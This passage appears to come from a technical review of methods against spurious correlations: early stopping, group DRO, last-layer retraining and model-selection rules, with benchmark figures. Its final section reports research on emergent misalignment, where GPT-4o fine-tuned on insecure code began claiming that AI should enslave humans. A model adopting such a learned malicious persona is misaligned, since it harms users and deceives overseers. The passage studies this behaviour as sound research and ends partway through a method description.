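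Models overfit small groups more, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With a strong penalty on large weights, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

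*Just Train Twice* needs group labels only for validation. It trains one model briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats each of the first model's mistakes many times. The following table reconstructs the effect on Waterbirds from the published breakdown of those mistakes, using an illustrative 50-fold repetition.

| Group | Training images | First model's mistakes | Share of data after 50-fold repetition |
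|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 21% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 44% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | about 69 | 20% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 14% |

In the second model's training data, the background would match the bird about 65% of the time instead of 95%. More than half of the first model's mistakes are waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right answer. *Just Train Twice* attributes these mistakes to the rarity of waterbirds in general. Removing them lowers the second model's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every mistake with a random image from the same group lowers it by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters much more than the particular images.

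Training of the first model has to stop while it still fails on minority examples. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well. With many more epochs, the first model would fit nearly all its training examples, leaving few mistakes to collect.

### Fixed-epoch stopping against group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues trained standard and group DRO models to convergence and then again for a small preset number of epochs: one instead of 300 on Waterbirds, one instead of 50 on CelebA, and three instead of 20 on MultiNLI. Worst-group test accuracies were as follows:

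| | Standard, to convergence | Standard, few epochs | Group DRO, to convergence | Group DRO, few epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 6.7% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 25.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Their explanation starts with the converged models, which fit at least 99% of the training examples in every group. A model with almost no loss on any example has both a low average loss and a low worst-group loss, so it already satisfies both objectives and leaves group DRO nothing to correct. This explains the ties on CelebA and MultiNLI but not the 17-point lead on Waterbirds, where the two objectives evidently led to different models with the same near-perfect training accuracy.

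A model stopped after one epoch cannot fit every example, so the training objective determines which ones it fits poorly. Standard training fits minority examples poorly, but its average test accuracy on Waterbirds was still 93.8%. Group DRO must account for every group, and its worst-group accuracy was 74.2% in training and 86.0% in testing.

A strong weight penalty had a similar effect, lowering the worst-group accuracy of standard training to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, while group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.7%. The drop to 6.7% is therefore not specific to early stopping. On these image datasets, regularizing a standard model without checking its accuracy on minority groups mostly removed what it had learned about them.

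In a separate comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the epoch and the strength of the penalty by worst-group validation accuracy:

| | Standard training | Group reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Selection no longer hurts standard training, but it improves on the converged model by only 3.7 points on Waterbirds, 6.7 on CelebA and 0.7 on MultiNLI. Group DRO leads by 28, 41 and 11 points and loses 1 to 4 points of average accuracy, so on these figures early stopping is not competitive.

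### A much stronger standard baseline

Idrissi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about Waterbirds. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, trained each combination five times, and chose both the settings and the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows mean worst-group test accuracy with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
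|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| Class reweighting | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
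| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

On Waterbirds, standard training matches Just Train Twice and trails group DRO by 1.6 points, which is less than group DRO's variation between runs. Group subsampling beats standard training by 3.6 points, too much for that kind of variation to explain. On CelebA, standard training trails group DRO by 7.2 points.

MultiNLI is unusual in that only group DRO clearly outperforms standard training. The other methods, including the two that balance the groups, do about as well as standard training. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too blunt for a shortcut that appears in only a small share of the sentence pairs. Subsampling removes the correlation completely but leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, whereas group DRO can shift its weights only as much as the losses require.

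On CivilComments, standard training is 10.7 points behind group reweighting. Class reweighting, which uses no group labels, closes 6.2 points of that gap. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, so much of the gap may come from the rarity of toxic comments rather than from mentions of identity.

The tie with Just Train Twice is somewhat doubtful, because 50 random combinations search that method's six settings less thoroughly than standard training's four. *Just Train Twice* reports 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA, 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments, and Idrissi and colleagues got lower scores for the method on all four. Compared with the reported scores, the well-tuned standard model is within 1.5 points on the two image datasets but 5 and 8 points lower on the two text datasets.

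### Why 6.7% and 85.5% can both be right

The two Waterbirds figures come from very different amounts of training:

| | Sagawa, one epoch | Sagawa, 300 epochs | Idrissi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Updates before the kept checkpoint | 38 | about 11,000 | about 309,000 |
| How the epoch was set | In advance | In advance | By worst-group validation accuracy |
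| Worst-group test accuracy | 6.7% | 60.0% | 85.5% |

The best epoch for the 85.5% model was, on average, the 257th of 360, so it is not an early checkpoint in the ordinary sense. By then it had received about 8,000 times as many updates as the one-epoch model, each at a tenth of the learning rate. These numbers are consistent with a network that learns the background first and the bird later, as in setting 3 of the worked example. In such a run, a preset stop after one epoch comes while the network still relies on the background, whereas a validation rule with enough patience continues training until the network has learned the bird.

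Sagawa and colleagues also chose the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy but reached only 63.7%, so the other 22 points must come from something else in the set-up. They tried three penalty strengths at one batch size, while Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and tried batch sizes from 2 to 128. The five best standard settings on Waterbirds had an average batch size of 4, and Li, Gai and Zhang also found, in experiments with coloured digits, that small batches weaken the shortcut.

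But batch size cannot fully explain the gap. It is even wider on CelebA (47.8% against 79.7%), where the best setting Idrissi and colleagues found used batches of 128, the same size as in the earlier study. Neither paper isolates the cause.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) proposes a way to infer missing group labels. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that removes the training examples that most harm performance on the worst group. Both papers compare their methods with standard ones on Waterbirds.

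| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, epoch chosen by validation | 63.7% | not tested | 91.4% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 85.6% | 87.1% |
| Han and Zou | 62.6% | 83.8% | 89.9% |
| Jain and colleagues | 57.9% | 63.6% | 72.5% |

The second 91.4% is probably a copy of the first, since the scores for CelebA and MultiNLI also match to the decimal. Even so, group DRO's lead over standard training ranges from 1.6 to 27.7 points on the same dataset, and the best standard model beats the worst group DRO model by 13 points. Comparing a new method's score with a standard-training score from someone else's paper is therefore weak evidence about which method is better. Researchers need to run both methods in the same set-up, with the same search over settings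 and the same rule for choosing the epoch.

### Debiasing methods need early stopping too

Standard training is not the method that depends most on an early stop. These are the average epochs at which the best settings of Idrissi and colleagues peaked on the validation set:

| | Epochs trained | Standard training | Group reweighting | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 360 | 257 | 3 | 175 | 6 |
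| CelebA | 60 | 40 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| MultiNLI | 7 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| CivilComments | 7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Batch sizes differ between the settings, so an epoch does not always contain the same number of updates. Even so, on Waterbirds, group reweighting and group DRO peak within the first 2% of the run and then get worse, while group subsampling stays fairly stable.

The effect of reweighting fades during training because reweighting acts only through the loss. Once a flexible network fits every training example, the losses are close to zero, and multiplying them changes very little. For linear classifiers on separable data, the effect vanishes in the limit, because unregularized logistic regression approaches the largest-margin classifier, which is the same for any positive example weights. Subsampling has a lasting effect because the discarded examples can no longer influence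 the margin.

Repeating examples from the smallest group makes the problem worse. By the third epoch on Waterbirds, a model trained with reweighting has seen each waterbird on land about 64 times, but only about 64% of the landbirds on land at least once. Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting with early stopping therefore resembles subsampling. For CelebA, they say the model has seen 44% of the majority group after three epochs. Their formula gives 44% after one epoch and about 83% after three, so the resemblance is weaker there than they suggest.

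They also measured worst-group accuracy without regularization, choosing only among models with weak weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and no early stopping. The changes below are averages over the four datasets.

| Training method | Free choice of settings and epoch | Weak weight decay, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 64.2% |
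| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 69.7% |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% |

Standard training loses 9.4 points when it gives up both early stopping and the option of stronger weight decay. Losing early stopping alone should lower the result by no more than that, since a developer could still choose a stronger weight decay. The comparison between columns is more useful. With early stopping and tuning, standard training reaches 73.5%, which beats both group reweighting and group DRO when those run to the end with weak weight decay, even though they use group labels for every training example. Only group subsampling's result changes little between the two settings.

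Han and Zou measured the effect of early stopping separately. Their method, GIC, infers the spurious attribute by training a classifier whose predictions correlate with the label in the training data but relate to it differently in a second dataset with different group proportions. An existing debiasing method then uses the inferred groups. For each debiasing method combined with GIC, they compared worst-group test accuracy with and without stopping at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

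| Method applied to the inferred groups | Waterbirds, no early stopping | Waterbirds, early stopping | CelebA, no early stopping | CelebA, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 77.1% | 80.2% | 76.7% | 82.1% |
| Subsampling | 80.0% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 86.1% |
| Upsampling | 77.7% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 87.2% |
| Mixup | 80.1% | 86.3% | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Mixup trains on blends of two examples that either share a label but differ in the spurious attribute, or share the attribute but differ in label. On CivilComments, early stopping raised mixup's worst-group accuracy from 67.6% to 72.5%.

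Early stopping helped in every row, by 2 to 6 points. This gain can be as large as the difference between methods. For example, on Waterbirds, Mixup without early stopping does no better than group DRO with it. If an experiment stops the debiasing method by worst-group accuracy but trains the standard model to the end, part of the measured improvement comes from the stopping rule. Han and Zou did not run the same test on standard training, so their results show what early stopping adds to debiasing methods but not how well it works alone.

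### Newer pretrained networks

The scores so far come mostly from ResNet-50 and BERT, which are now old. A better pretrained network might represent the core feature well enough that standard training works without debiasing. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) give some evidence on this in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. They froze the features of four pretrained image networks and trained only a final linear layer on Waterbirds and CelebA, using standard training and four debiasing methods.

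Standard training reached the range of the debiasing methods in only one of the eight combinations. With DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabeled images, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of about 84% on Waterbirds. The debiasing methods averaged between 63% and 95% across the settings, and the best of them reached 94.9% with the same DINOv2 features.

With the same network on CelebA, standard training reached only 20.3%, while the best debiasing method reached 84.6%. DINOv2 features thus make the bird easy to identify, but they don't make hair colour as easy to separate from gender. A strong pretrained network can't replace debiasing in general, so a developer has to check whether it is enough for the task at hand.

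These experiments do not test early stopping, because the standard layers trained until the optimizer finished and nobody chose among checkpoints. Octadion and colleagues also retrained an entire ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, but they kept the last epoch, so this experiment does not test early stopping either. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with standard training, 73.8% with group DRO and 46.6% with group reweighting. The poor result for reweighting would fit a method that peaks early and then degrades, but it is only a hint, since group DRO also had a different optimizer and twice as many epochs.

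They mainly measure success by how often a set of predicted labels contains the right one. The classifier chooses the set by comparing each label's score with a threshold fitted on held-out data, aiming to include the right label 90% of the time. With a single threshold for all groups, a standard model on CLIP features (from a network pretrained on images and their captions) included the right label for 89% of all Waterbirds images but only 51% of those in the worst group.

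Fitting a separate threshold for each group raised the 51% to 85% without retraining. With separate thresholds, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by at most 2.4 points in any of the eight combinations. By this measure, standard training performs about as well as the debiasing methods, provided the developer has group labels for the held-out data or can predict the groups well.

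Coverage improves partly because the sets get larger. For the worst group in the CLIP example, the average set grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28, out of two possible. A set that contains both "waterbird" and "landbird" reflects the model's uncertainty but does not identify the bird. The gaps in accuracy remain for a developer who needs a single answer.

### When standard training keeps up

The strength of the confounding is a poor predictor of how far standard training falls behind the best method. Of the four benchmarks that Idrissi and colleagues used, Waterbirds has by far the strongest correlation between label and spurious attribute, yet standard training trails by only 3.6 points there, compared with 7.2 on CelebA, 10.4 on MultiNLI and 10.7 on CivilComments.

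A more likely explanation is that the core feature determines the label more clearly in some datasets than in others. A visible bird determines the label, so a network that learns to recognize birds well can be right in every group. Whether a comment is toxic, or whether one sentence follows from another, is often debatable, and no method got above 78% on the worst group of either text dataset. When a model cannot be right in every group, standard training gives up accuracy on the rare ones. Settings 2 and 3 of the worked example show the same contrast. Four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, especially since they also differ in size and type of input.

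The near-tie on Waterbirds also depended on a wide search over training settings. The fifth-best setting for standard training scored 79.4%, six points below the best, while the fifth-best for group subsampling still scored 87.9%. A developer who can try only a handful of settings should expect standard training to fall further behind than a comparison of the best scores would show.

If only the validation set has group labels, the alternatives are Just Train Twice and class reweighting. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice averages 0.6 points more than standard training over the four datasets, and class reweighting averages 2.7 points more. Class reweighting takes no longer per epoch than standard training, so it belongs in any baseline. It should use the same stopping rule, because its performance can also peak early and then decline.

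If the training examples have group labels, there is little reason to use early stopping on a standard model as the main defence. Group subsampling scores 5.3 points higher on average, takes 5 minutes per epoch instead of 39, and hardly depends on when training stops. The standard model is then mainly useful for checking whether the group labels help enough to justify obtaining them, which requires giving both methods the same hyperparameter search and validation set.

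## Spending the same unconfounded data on training instead

Early stopping can only choose among the checkpoints that confounded training produces. In setting 2 of the worked example, minority accuracy was 0% at every checkpoint, so there was no good checkpoint to select, even with unlimited balanced validation data. Fitting the model to the same balanced data would have solved the problem, because the spurious attribute has no correlation with the label there. Refitting the two weights gives 0.8 for the core attribute and 0 for the spurious one, with 90% accuracy in every group.

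Choosing one of 100 checkpoints also extracts at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information from the data, however large the dataset is. Fitting thousands of weights to the same data can extract far more, but it can overfit more easily.

### Last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining refits only the linear layer that turns a network's features into class scores. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their version deep feature reweighting. It has six steps:

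1. Train the whole network on the confounded data in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Remove the final layer and record the features of each held-out example. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 per image.
3. Rescale every feature to mean zero and standard deviation one on the held-out data.
4. Draw a balanced sample, with all of the smallest group and equally many random examples from each other group.
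5. Fit a logistic regression to the sample, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times and average the resulting weights.

They choose the penalty strength by fitting with each of seven values on half of the validation set and comparing worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on the whole set. On Waterbirds, each balanced sample contains about 500 images, and the ten samples together cover nearly all of the 1,199 in the validation set. The penalty matters because the features outnumber the images in a sample. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds drops from 92.9% to 87.7%.

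| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. They fall because the model stops using a shortcut that works on most of that data.

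Retraining helps this much because standard training often learns the core feature but gives it too little weight in the final layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network trained without any minority examples, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 94.7% on grey, so the confounded networks recognized birds almost as well but went wrong when the background contradicted the bird.

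On Waterbirds, much of that ability comes from pretraining. ImageNet features that had never been fine-tuned on the task reached 88.7% once the final layer was fitted to balanced data. Networks that started from random weights scored 6.9% after standard training and 53.9% after retraining, barely better than guessing. On CelebA, which has far more training images, retraining raised the score of networks that started from random weights from 39.8% to 85.0%.

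A much simpler shortcut can also keep a network from learning the core feature. In one test, a handwritten 0 or 1 appeared above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, the network's features were about as useful for telling cars from trucks as those of a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4% accuracy. When the digit didn't match the label in just 1% of the training images, refitting the last layer brought accuracy close to that of a network trained without the shortcut.

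### How the stopping epoch affects the features

Early stopping would still be worth doing before retraining if it improved the features themselves. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used last-layer retraining to separate the quality of a network's features from how heavily the network weights them. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 68.8% worst-group accuracy and early-stopped group DRO reached 90.6%. After last-layer retraining, they reached 91.1% and 90%. Across six datasets, no debiasing method's features beat those of standard training by more than one or two points.

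They also ran several debiasing methods with and without early stopping on worst-group validation accuracy:

| | Before retraining, full run | Before retraining, early-stopped | After retraining, full run | After retraining, early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, class reweighting | 65% | 74% | 90% | 89% |
| Waterbirds, group reweighting | 68% | 77% | 91% | 91% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 68% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
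| CelebA, class reweighting | 46% | 77% | 88% | 90% |
| CelebA, group reweighting | 49% | 84% | 85% | 90% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 66% | 91% | 90% | 91% |

Early stopping added 9 to 35 points before retraining but at most 5 afterwards. Most of its benefit therefore came from weighting the features better, which retraining does anyway. Strong regularization in general did little to improve the features on most benchmarks, whereas architecture and pretraining mattered a great deal. With ConvNext, a newer pretrained network, standard training followed by retraining reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

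In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) measured the effect of the stopping epoch in standard training. They trained a network on 70% of the Waterbirds training set, then refitted the last layer at different epochs by running group DRO on the other 30%.

| Epoch of the features | Worst-group validation accuracy before retraining | Worst-group test accuracy after retraining |
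|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first) | near zero | 85.2% |
| 5 | 32.3% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 40.6% | 88.0% |
| 50 | 55.0% | 89.7% |
| 131 | 55.6% | 89.6% |
| 250 | 59.4% | 87.7% |

The classifier was useless after the first epoch, but its features were already good enough to reach 85.2% after retraining. Across epochs, the retrained results differed by only 4.5 points. The figures have no error bars, so the decline after epoch 50 may be noise.

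Epoch 131 had the highest average validation accuracy, so that measure was good enough for choosing features, even though it is a bad criterion for early stopping. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that worst-group accuracy after retraining rises roughly in line with accuracy on the training distribution. A developer can therefore choose the feature extractor with ordinary, confounded validation data and save the unconfounded examples for retraining the last layer.

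### Retraining with fewer labels

The last layer should be trained on examples the network has not already seen. When Nguyen and colleagues reused the training examples, worst-group accuracy was 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA, compared with 89.6% and 90.6% when they held out 30% of the training data. Once a network has memorized its minority examples, their features no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group.

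The held-out set can be small. With only 5% of the validation set, about 60 images for Waterbirds, retraining still reached 87.8% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA. Just Train Twice, which uses the labels only for tuning, scored 76.0% on Waterbirds, also with 5%.

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tried to avoid using group labels. Their simplest method balances the classes instead of the groups when refitting the last layer. The first column below shows class-balanced standard training on the training and held-out data combined.

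| Worst-group test accuracy | Class-balanced standard training | Class-balanced retraining | Retraining on disagreements | Group-balanced retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 67.2% | 73.7% | 83.9% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.4% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 64.7% | 70.7% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes in the Waterbirds validation set also balances the groups, so the result there is less impressive than it looks. On CelebA, class balancing leaves a large gap, and on MultiNLI it does worse than standard training.

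The disagreement method closes most of these gaps. It runs the fully trained network and an early-stopped checkpoint on unlabelled held-out data, obtains labels only where their predictions differ, and fine-tunes the last layer of the full network on those examples. The worst group is overrepresented among the disagreements, and as few as 20 labels can be enough. Unlike Just Train Twice, the method also works when the early checkpoint does better than the full network on minority examples, as on CivilComments. It still needs a small group-labelled set to choose its settings.

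LaBonte and colleagues also improved accuracy without extra data. They split the training set at random, trained the network on one part and refitted the last layer on the other with balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17 points over class-balanced standard training on the full set, and they used no group labels, even for model selection. Both parts are equally confounded, and the researchers have no explanation for the improvement.

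### Distilling from a small clean subset

Retraining only the last layer leaves the earlier layers as they were after confounded training. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) use unconfounded data to influence the earlier layers too. They train a "teacher" network on a small subset without the shortcut. They then use knowledge distillation, training a "student" network on the remaining, confounded data while pushing its predictions towards the teacher's.

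The two networks are compared at several depths. Small linear classifiers, called probes, predict the label from the features at each intermediate layer. The student minimizes

L = cross-entropy + Σ KL(student's prediction at layer i ‖ teacher's prediction at layer i)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and the sum also includes the final output. The extra terms penalize a student that becomes confident at a layer where the teacher is still unsure, as tends to happen when a network finds an easy shortcut.

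Boland and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions: faint noise, or a small square in a fixed or random position. They measured the gap in sensitivity (the share of positive cases that the model detects) between images where the shortcut agrees with the label and images where it does not. A gap of 1 means complete reliance on the shortcut. These are the results at a 95% correlation, with a teacher trained on 20% of the data:

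| | Standard training | Distilled student | Training without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| X-rays, fixed square | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| X-rays, random square | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Skin, noise | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skin, random square | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Matching only the final outputs was much less effective. For the fixed square on X-rays, with a perfect correlation, it left a gap of 0.66 instead of 0.08. A teacher trained on 5% of the skin data (56 images) still helped substantially. But the subset has to be clean. For noise and the fixed square, results got noticeably worse when even 5% of the teacher's positive images contained the shortcut.

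The standard models in this experiment already used early stopping with an unconfounded validation set, in which the shortcut was equally common in both classes. Training stopped once validation loss had not improved for 15 epochs. The gaps were still between 0.70 and 0.96. Longer patience, or selection by worst-group accuracy, might have done better.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

The distillation results probably overstate the advantage over rival methods. Boland and colleagues describe using the clean subset to train only the teacher, and they ran the rivals at recommended settings without tuning. Their main tables omit both last-layer retraining on the same clean images and the teacher's own scores, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than distillation.

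In a fair comparison, every method gets the same unconfounded labelled examples, which can be split in any way between fitting and selection. Every method also gets the same number of settings to try and is evaluated on the same separate test set. Early stopping would use all the examples for selection, while last-layer retraining would use most of them for fitting.

By this standard, the "before" scores from Kirichenko and colleagues are too weak a baseline, because their standard models used neither group labels nor early stopping. The standard models from Idrissi and colleagues are a better baseline because they were selected with group labels. The CivilComments row uses the retraining scores from Izmailov and colleagues, who used the same coarse version of the dataset as Idrissi and colleagues.

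| Worst-group test accuracy | Standard, labels unused | Standard, labels used for selection | Labels used for last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 85.5% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 79.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 67.6% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (coarse) | 61% | 61.3% | 79% |

On CelebA, retraining's advantage shrinks from 41 points to 9. It is still 7 to 18 points across the four datasets, even though the selected models came from 50 combinations of settings and only the penalty was tuned for retraining. The scores come from separate studies, so differences in set-up could account for a few points.

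Retraining also depends less on how well the first stage of training goes. Across eight training configurations on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards.

As another baseline, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced validation images alone and reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. On both datasets, training on these few hundred unconfounded images gave a higher score than using them to choose carefully among standard models trained on the full confounded set.

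### The DomainBed rule

Some benchmarks restrict model selection as well as training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which tests algorithms that learn from several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and then classify images from a domain they have not seen. One of its selection methods uses validation data from the test domain but limits each algorithm to 20 queries, one for each random combination of settings. This method trains all models for the same fixed number of steps and considers only the final checkpoint, which rules out early stopping.

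The argument for the rule is that choosing a model is a way of learning from data. With unlimited access to the test domain, a researcher could train on it, and the benchmark would no longer measure performance on an unseen domain. Scoring 100 checkpoints from each of 20 runs would raise the number of queries from 20 to 2,000. Even with the limit, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider selecting models on the test domain valid benchmarking, and they ask researchers to label such results clearly.

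One drawback of the rule is that the final checkpoint may not represent its run well, as in setting 1 of the worked example. Methods that peak early, as group DRO does on Waterbirds, would then look worse than they are in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that the limit can make results too pessimistic because it allows fewer combinations of settings. They mention adding random noise to the reported accuracies as another way to control access.

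The usual alternative is validation data from the training domains, which contains the same confounder as the training data. On Colored MNIST, standard training and invariant risk minimization (a method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every domain) both score about 52% when models are selected on such data. When they are selected using 20 queries to the test domain, the two methods score 58.5% and 70.2%, so confounded validation hid a 12-point difference. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports checkpoints that score well on training-domain validation data but badly on the test domain, and attributes much of the problem to spurious correlations in the validation set.

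The rule makes sense for a benchmark of algorithms meant to work without data from the target domain. A developer who has such data doesn't have to ignore it. If repeated selection is already a weak form of training on the data, the developer should consider training on it directly. Kirichenko and colleagues give the same advice to anyone with group-labelled examples.

### When early stopping is the better use

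Retraining worked on Waterbirds with six or seven labelled images in each of the smaller groups, so early stopping has the advantage only with fewer images than that, at least when the pretrained features are good. With two images from a group, a layer with 2,048 inputs can fit both exactly and learn little, and no images are left to check the result. Two images can still help to reject a bad checkpoint, because a checkpoint that relies on the background will get both wrong, while one that is right 90% of the time in that group has only a 1% chance of getting both wrong.

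A hospital might let a developer test a model on its patients' X-rays but not train one on them. Early stopping needs only a score for each checkpoint, so the hospital could run the checkpoints itself and return the group accuracies without releasing any images. The developer should still agree on the number of checkpoints in advance, for the same reason that DomainBed sets a limit, and hold some patients out of checkpoint selection for a final test.

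Retraining the last layer only reweights existing features, so it cannot fix core features that the network never learned well, as the 53.9% for Waterbirds networks without pretraining shows. Early stopping helps only if an earlier checkpoint has better features, for instance because long fine-tuning damaged those from pretraining. To find out, the developer can refit the last layer at several checkpoints and compare worst-group accuracy on held-out examples. If every result is poor, the network needs better pretraining or more counterexamples in its training data.

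## Early stopping when fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it one task. If every example in that dataset has an unwanted trait, the model can learn the trait along with the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that all contained a security flaw and didn't warn about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

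Broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was equally insecure but the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent behind the answers matters more than the code.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan et al., 2026) treats the trait as a spurious feature. The people who built the dataset asked for hidden flaws, so every example combines the task (writing vulnerable code) with the persona of a malicious programmer, and the two are perfectly confounded. The classroom examples serve as a minority group because they contain the task without the persona.

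The analogy is imperfect. A background is a property of the input, whereas the persona is a property of the answers the model learns to give. The damage also appears on questions outside the task, so no group of coding examples would reveal it, and a developer needs to score task skill and alignment separately. There is always an aligned checkpoint, the model before fine-tuning, but it lacks the skill. Early stopping can help only if the model learns the skill before the trait, just as the core feature is learned first in setting 1 of the worked example. And when the task itself is harmful, such as giving bad medical advice, the distinction between core and spurious features becomes less clear.

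### Does the skill come first?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for such checkpoints in 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They also repeated the GPT-4o experiment. They trained each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds for all but one model. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each run was one epoch of 5,400 examples, or 43 steps. They report saving a checkpoint every five steps, about eight per run, but most of the safe steps they list for insecure code are multiples of four.

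They measured task skill on held-out coding prompts. If s is a model's code-security score, which falls as it learns to write insecure code, then

task skill = 100 × (s_start − s_now) / (s_start − s_end)

so the final checkpoint has 100% by definition.

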